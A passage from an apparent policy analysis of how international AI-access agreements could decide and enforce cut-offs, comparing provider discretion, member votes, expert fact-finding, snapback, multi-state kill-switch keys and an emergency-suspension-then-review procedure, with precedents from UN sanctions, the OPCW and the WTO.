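It can be hard to tell who decides even within the provider's government. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed Commerce to issue it. WilmerHale read this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed. A recipient judging whether its access is safe would have to follow all three agencies.

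### Four ways to decide

An agreement could leave the decision to the provider, as in June, or give it to someone else.

| Who decides | Speed | Likely errors | Likely bias | Assurance for a complying recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider alone | Hours | Acts on weak evidence, or overlooks a breach by a state it needs | Its own interests and domestic quarrels | Weak |
| A vote of the members | Weeks to years | Leaves real breaches unpunished | Voters protect their friends | Strong only for states with powerful friends |
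| Technical experts find the facts, then members vote | Months to years | Fewer false findings, but members may ignore true ones | Mostly in the vote | Fairly strong |
| An automatic penalty that only a decision can stop | Days to weeks, if the agreement sets deadlines | Lets a mistaken accusation through | Favours whoever can start the process | Depends on what starts it |

A council that is slow to withdraw a benefit can deter breaches as well as a provider that is too quick to do so. If a complying state faces a 10 per cent risk each year of being cut off by the provider, the threat deters breaches that would gain the state up to about 241. If a council never punished a complying state but acted on only half of all breaches, that limit would be about 251, and a complying state would expect the benefit to be worth 100 over time instead of 53. This assumes that a cut-off only punishes. If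 it could also stop a breakout under way, for instance by ending access to rented computing power, the council's hesitation would do much more harm.

**A vote of the members** is how the United Nations Security Council usually imposes sanctions. A resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea for its missile tests, which the other 13 members supported. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions. Russia was by then using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, according to the United States and others. A member with a veto can therefore block new sanctions on a violator and end the monitoring of existing ones.

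The draft by Scher and colleagues, in which the United States and China must agree, has the same weakness. MIRI's other version, in which a majority of 15 members decides, avoids it. But a provider that lost the vote would be required to keep supplying a state it believed was cheating, and would probably stop anyway.

A violation is harder to deny when **one body establishes the facts and another decides the penalty**. In April 2020, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. In April 2021, the member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Russia opposed the suspension but had no veto. The IAEA has a similar division, in which its staff report and its Board decides, as in the Iranian case of 2007. Syria's penalty came a year after the finding and four years after the attacks,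 so an AI agreement would need strict deadlines for both the investigation and the decision.

With **an automatic penalty**, states cannot protect a violator by doing nothing. The best-known version is *snapback*, from the 2015 Iran deal. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, but a veto would only bring the sanctions back, so Russia and China could not use theirs to shield Iran.

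Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

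Iran, Russia and China deny that this was valid. They argue that the three European governments had broken their own promises under the deal and not properly used its dispute procedure. The Europeans reply that they started that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had gone far beyond the deal's limits. Resolution 2231 named no independent body to settle the question. Russia and China treat both the resolution and the old sanctions as having expired on 18 October 2025.

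In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the deal's snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members objected that it was no longer a participant, and most governments ignored its announcement that the sanctions were back. Even if a procedure makes a penalty automatic, other states still have to apply it. If China rejected a finding that a recipient of AI benefits had broken the agreement, it could keep supplying that recipient with models.

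The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a safer trigger because it depends on an independent judgement, whereas snapback needed only one participant's accusation. Before 1995 a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required everyone's consent. Under the present rule, called *reverse consensus*, a panel's ruling stands unless every member rejects it, including the country that won. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can get permission under the same voting rule to impose trade penalties, and arbitrators can check that the penalties match the harm.

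Even so, the WTO system has stalled because appointing appeal judges still requires ordinary consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few members to hear a case. A country that loses can still appeal, and the ruling can't take effect while the appeal is pending. Indonesia appealed in December 2022, after losing to the EU over its ban on exporting nickel ore. An AI agreement with reverse consensus should therefore also specify who appoints the inspectors and judges if members can't agree.

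### When several states hold the keys

A shutdown could also depend on cryptographic keys held by several states. Scher and colleagues mention two versions, a kill switch and a licence that several states must renew for chips to keep working. If three states hold the keys and all three must sign, any one of them can prevent a shutdown under the kill switch by refusing, whereas under the licence the same refusal would cause a shutdown.

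Suppose three states hold keys, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case.

| Who can shut down the data centre | Chance of an unjustified shutdown | Chance that a justified shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state (or a licence that all three must renew) | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any two states | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Only all three together | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of the three looks best, but only if the states judge independently. If two of them are close allies that always act together, they control the outcome, and both error rates rise to 10 per cent. The recipient would want at least one keyholder that doesn't depend on the provider. The recipient itself shouldn't hold a key that a shutdown requires, because it could then block its own punishment.

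A keyholder could also abuse its position without wanting a shutdown. Before each renewal it could demand a trade concession, much as the United States asked Hawaii for Pearl Harbor. The agreement could discourage this by renewing the licence automatically unless two states object, but that would turn the licence back into a kill switch. The chips would keep working until they received a shutdown order, so a recipient planning a breakout would try to disconnect them. If the licence had to be actively renewed, disconnected chips would stop working.

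Keys also matter less than physical control. The state that hosts the data centre can cut the power or seize the building no matter who holds the keys, and the company that designed the locking component may know how to bypass it.

Shared keys can fail by accident too. The internet's address system depends on a master key that officials use in a ceremony about four times a year. Seven volunteers from different countries hold credentials for each of the two sites, and at least three must attend. In February 2020 the organisers had to postpone a ceremony for several days because a safe wouldn't open. The address system kept working because they prepare signatures months ahead, but a data centre that needed a new licence every day would have shut down.

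### The case for discretion and the case for protection

A provider can reasonably argue that some decisions can't wait for a council or be explained to one. Its evidence might come from an informant, as it did in Taiwan in 1988, and showing that evidence to 15 governments could expose the source. A recipient that learned of an investigation could also empty a building before inspectors arrived. The June order followed the same reasoning, since officials believed they had found a flaw that attackers could use immediately. Commerce's spokesman later called the speed of the government's work a success.

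A recipient would want notice, reasons, a way to appeal, and compensation for mistakes. In June foreign governments received no notice and no published reasons. They could lobby Washington, but no agreement allowed them to appeal or claim for their losses. Anthropic asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse those excluded have. It contrasts the American government's early access to new models, which depends on a classified threshold, with the EU's power to inspect models, which rests on a published law.

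Secret evidence and a right of appeal are hard to combine, but the UN has partly managed it. In 2001 the Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that this breached his rights, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The Security Council then created an independent ombudsperson to review such listings. Since 2011, a form of reverse consensus has worked in favour of the accused. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions end after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides to keep them or a member refers the case to the Council.

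The ombudsperson can't force a government to hand over its intelligence, though. A government that refuses may lose the case, so it has to decide whether the listing or the secret matters more. An AI provider would face the same choice before a review panel. It could ease the problem by using secret intelligence only to tell inspectors where to look, and then basing its case on what they found.

### Emergency suspension followed by review

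Under the brief emergency suspension suggested earlier, the provider would suspend the benefit on its own, and an independent body would then decide what happened next. Temporary restraining orders in American federal courts work similarly. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days. The party that asked for it usually has to provide security to cover the other side's losses if the order was wrong.

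For an AI agreement, the procedure might run as follows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provider suspends everything except protected services, and tells the recipient which rule it suspects it of breaking |
| 3 | The provider gives its evidence to a panel of technical experts appointed in advance, some of them cleared to see secrets |
| 10 | Inspectors have visited the suspected site |
| 25 | The panel publishes its finding, leaving out secret sources |
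| 30 | If the panel has found no breach, the benefit returns. If it has found one, the agreed penalty applies unless two thirds of the members vote against it |

If the recipient kept the inspectors out, the one-month limit on the suspension would stop running, since otherwise the recipient could recover the benefit by refusing them entry for a month. The provider could not suspend the benefit again on the same evidence.

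A complying recipient would lose little under this arrangement. Even if the provider wrongly suspended the benefit for a month every year, the recipient could expect it to be worth about 92 over time, and the threat of withdrawal would deter breaches that gain the recipient up to about 423. Both figures are far higher than under a 10 per cent yearly risk of a permanent cut-off. If the panel confirmed only three quarters of real breaches, the limit would still be about 329. These figures assume that the panel never confirms a false accusation and that civilians can manage for a month on the protected services.

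Compensation could come from a deposit held abroad. The provider could owe nothing for a mistake made on reasonable grounds, so that it would not be deterred from acting on real breaches. It could owe a heavy daily payment for any suspension that continued after day 30 without a finding.

The arrangement is weakest on day 30, when a provider that still believed the recipient was cheating could refuse to switch the model back on, and no panel could force it to. The provider would lose the deposit and some of its reputation, but it might accept those losses to prevent a breakout. A second provider, bound by the panel's findings, could supply the recipient in the meantime. Without one, the recipient would rely mainly on the first provider's wish to keep its other agreements.

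The procedure also wouldn't cover the events of June, because the suspected fault was in the model and not in any recipient's conduct. An agreement would need a separate rule for safety recalls. The rule could require a provider to withdraw a faulty model from everyone at once, including its own citizens, and to restore it to everyone at once. In June, Anthropic's customers all lost access together only because the company couldn't tell who was foreign. American institutions then regained Mythos 5 after two weeks, while the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until September.
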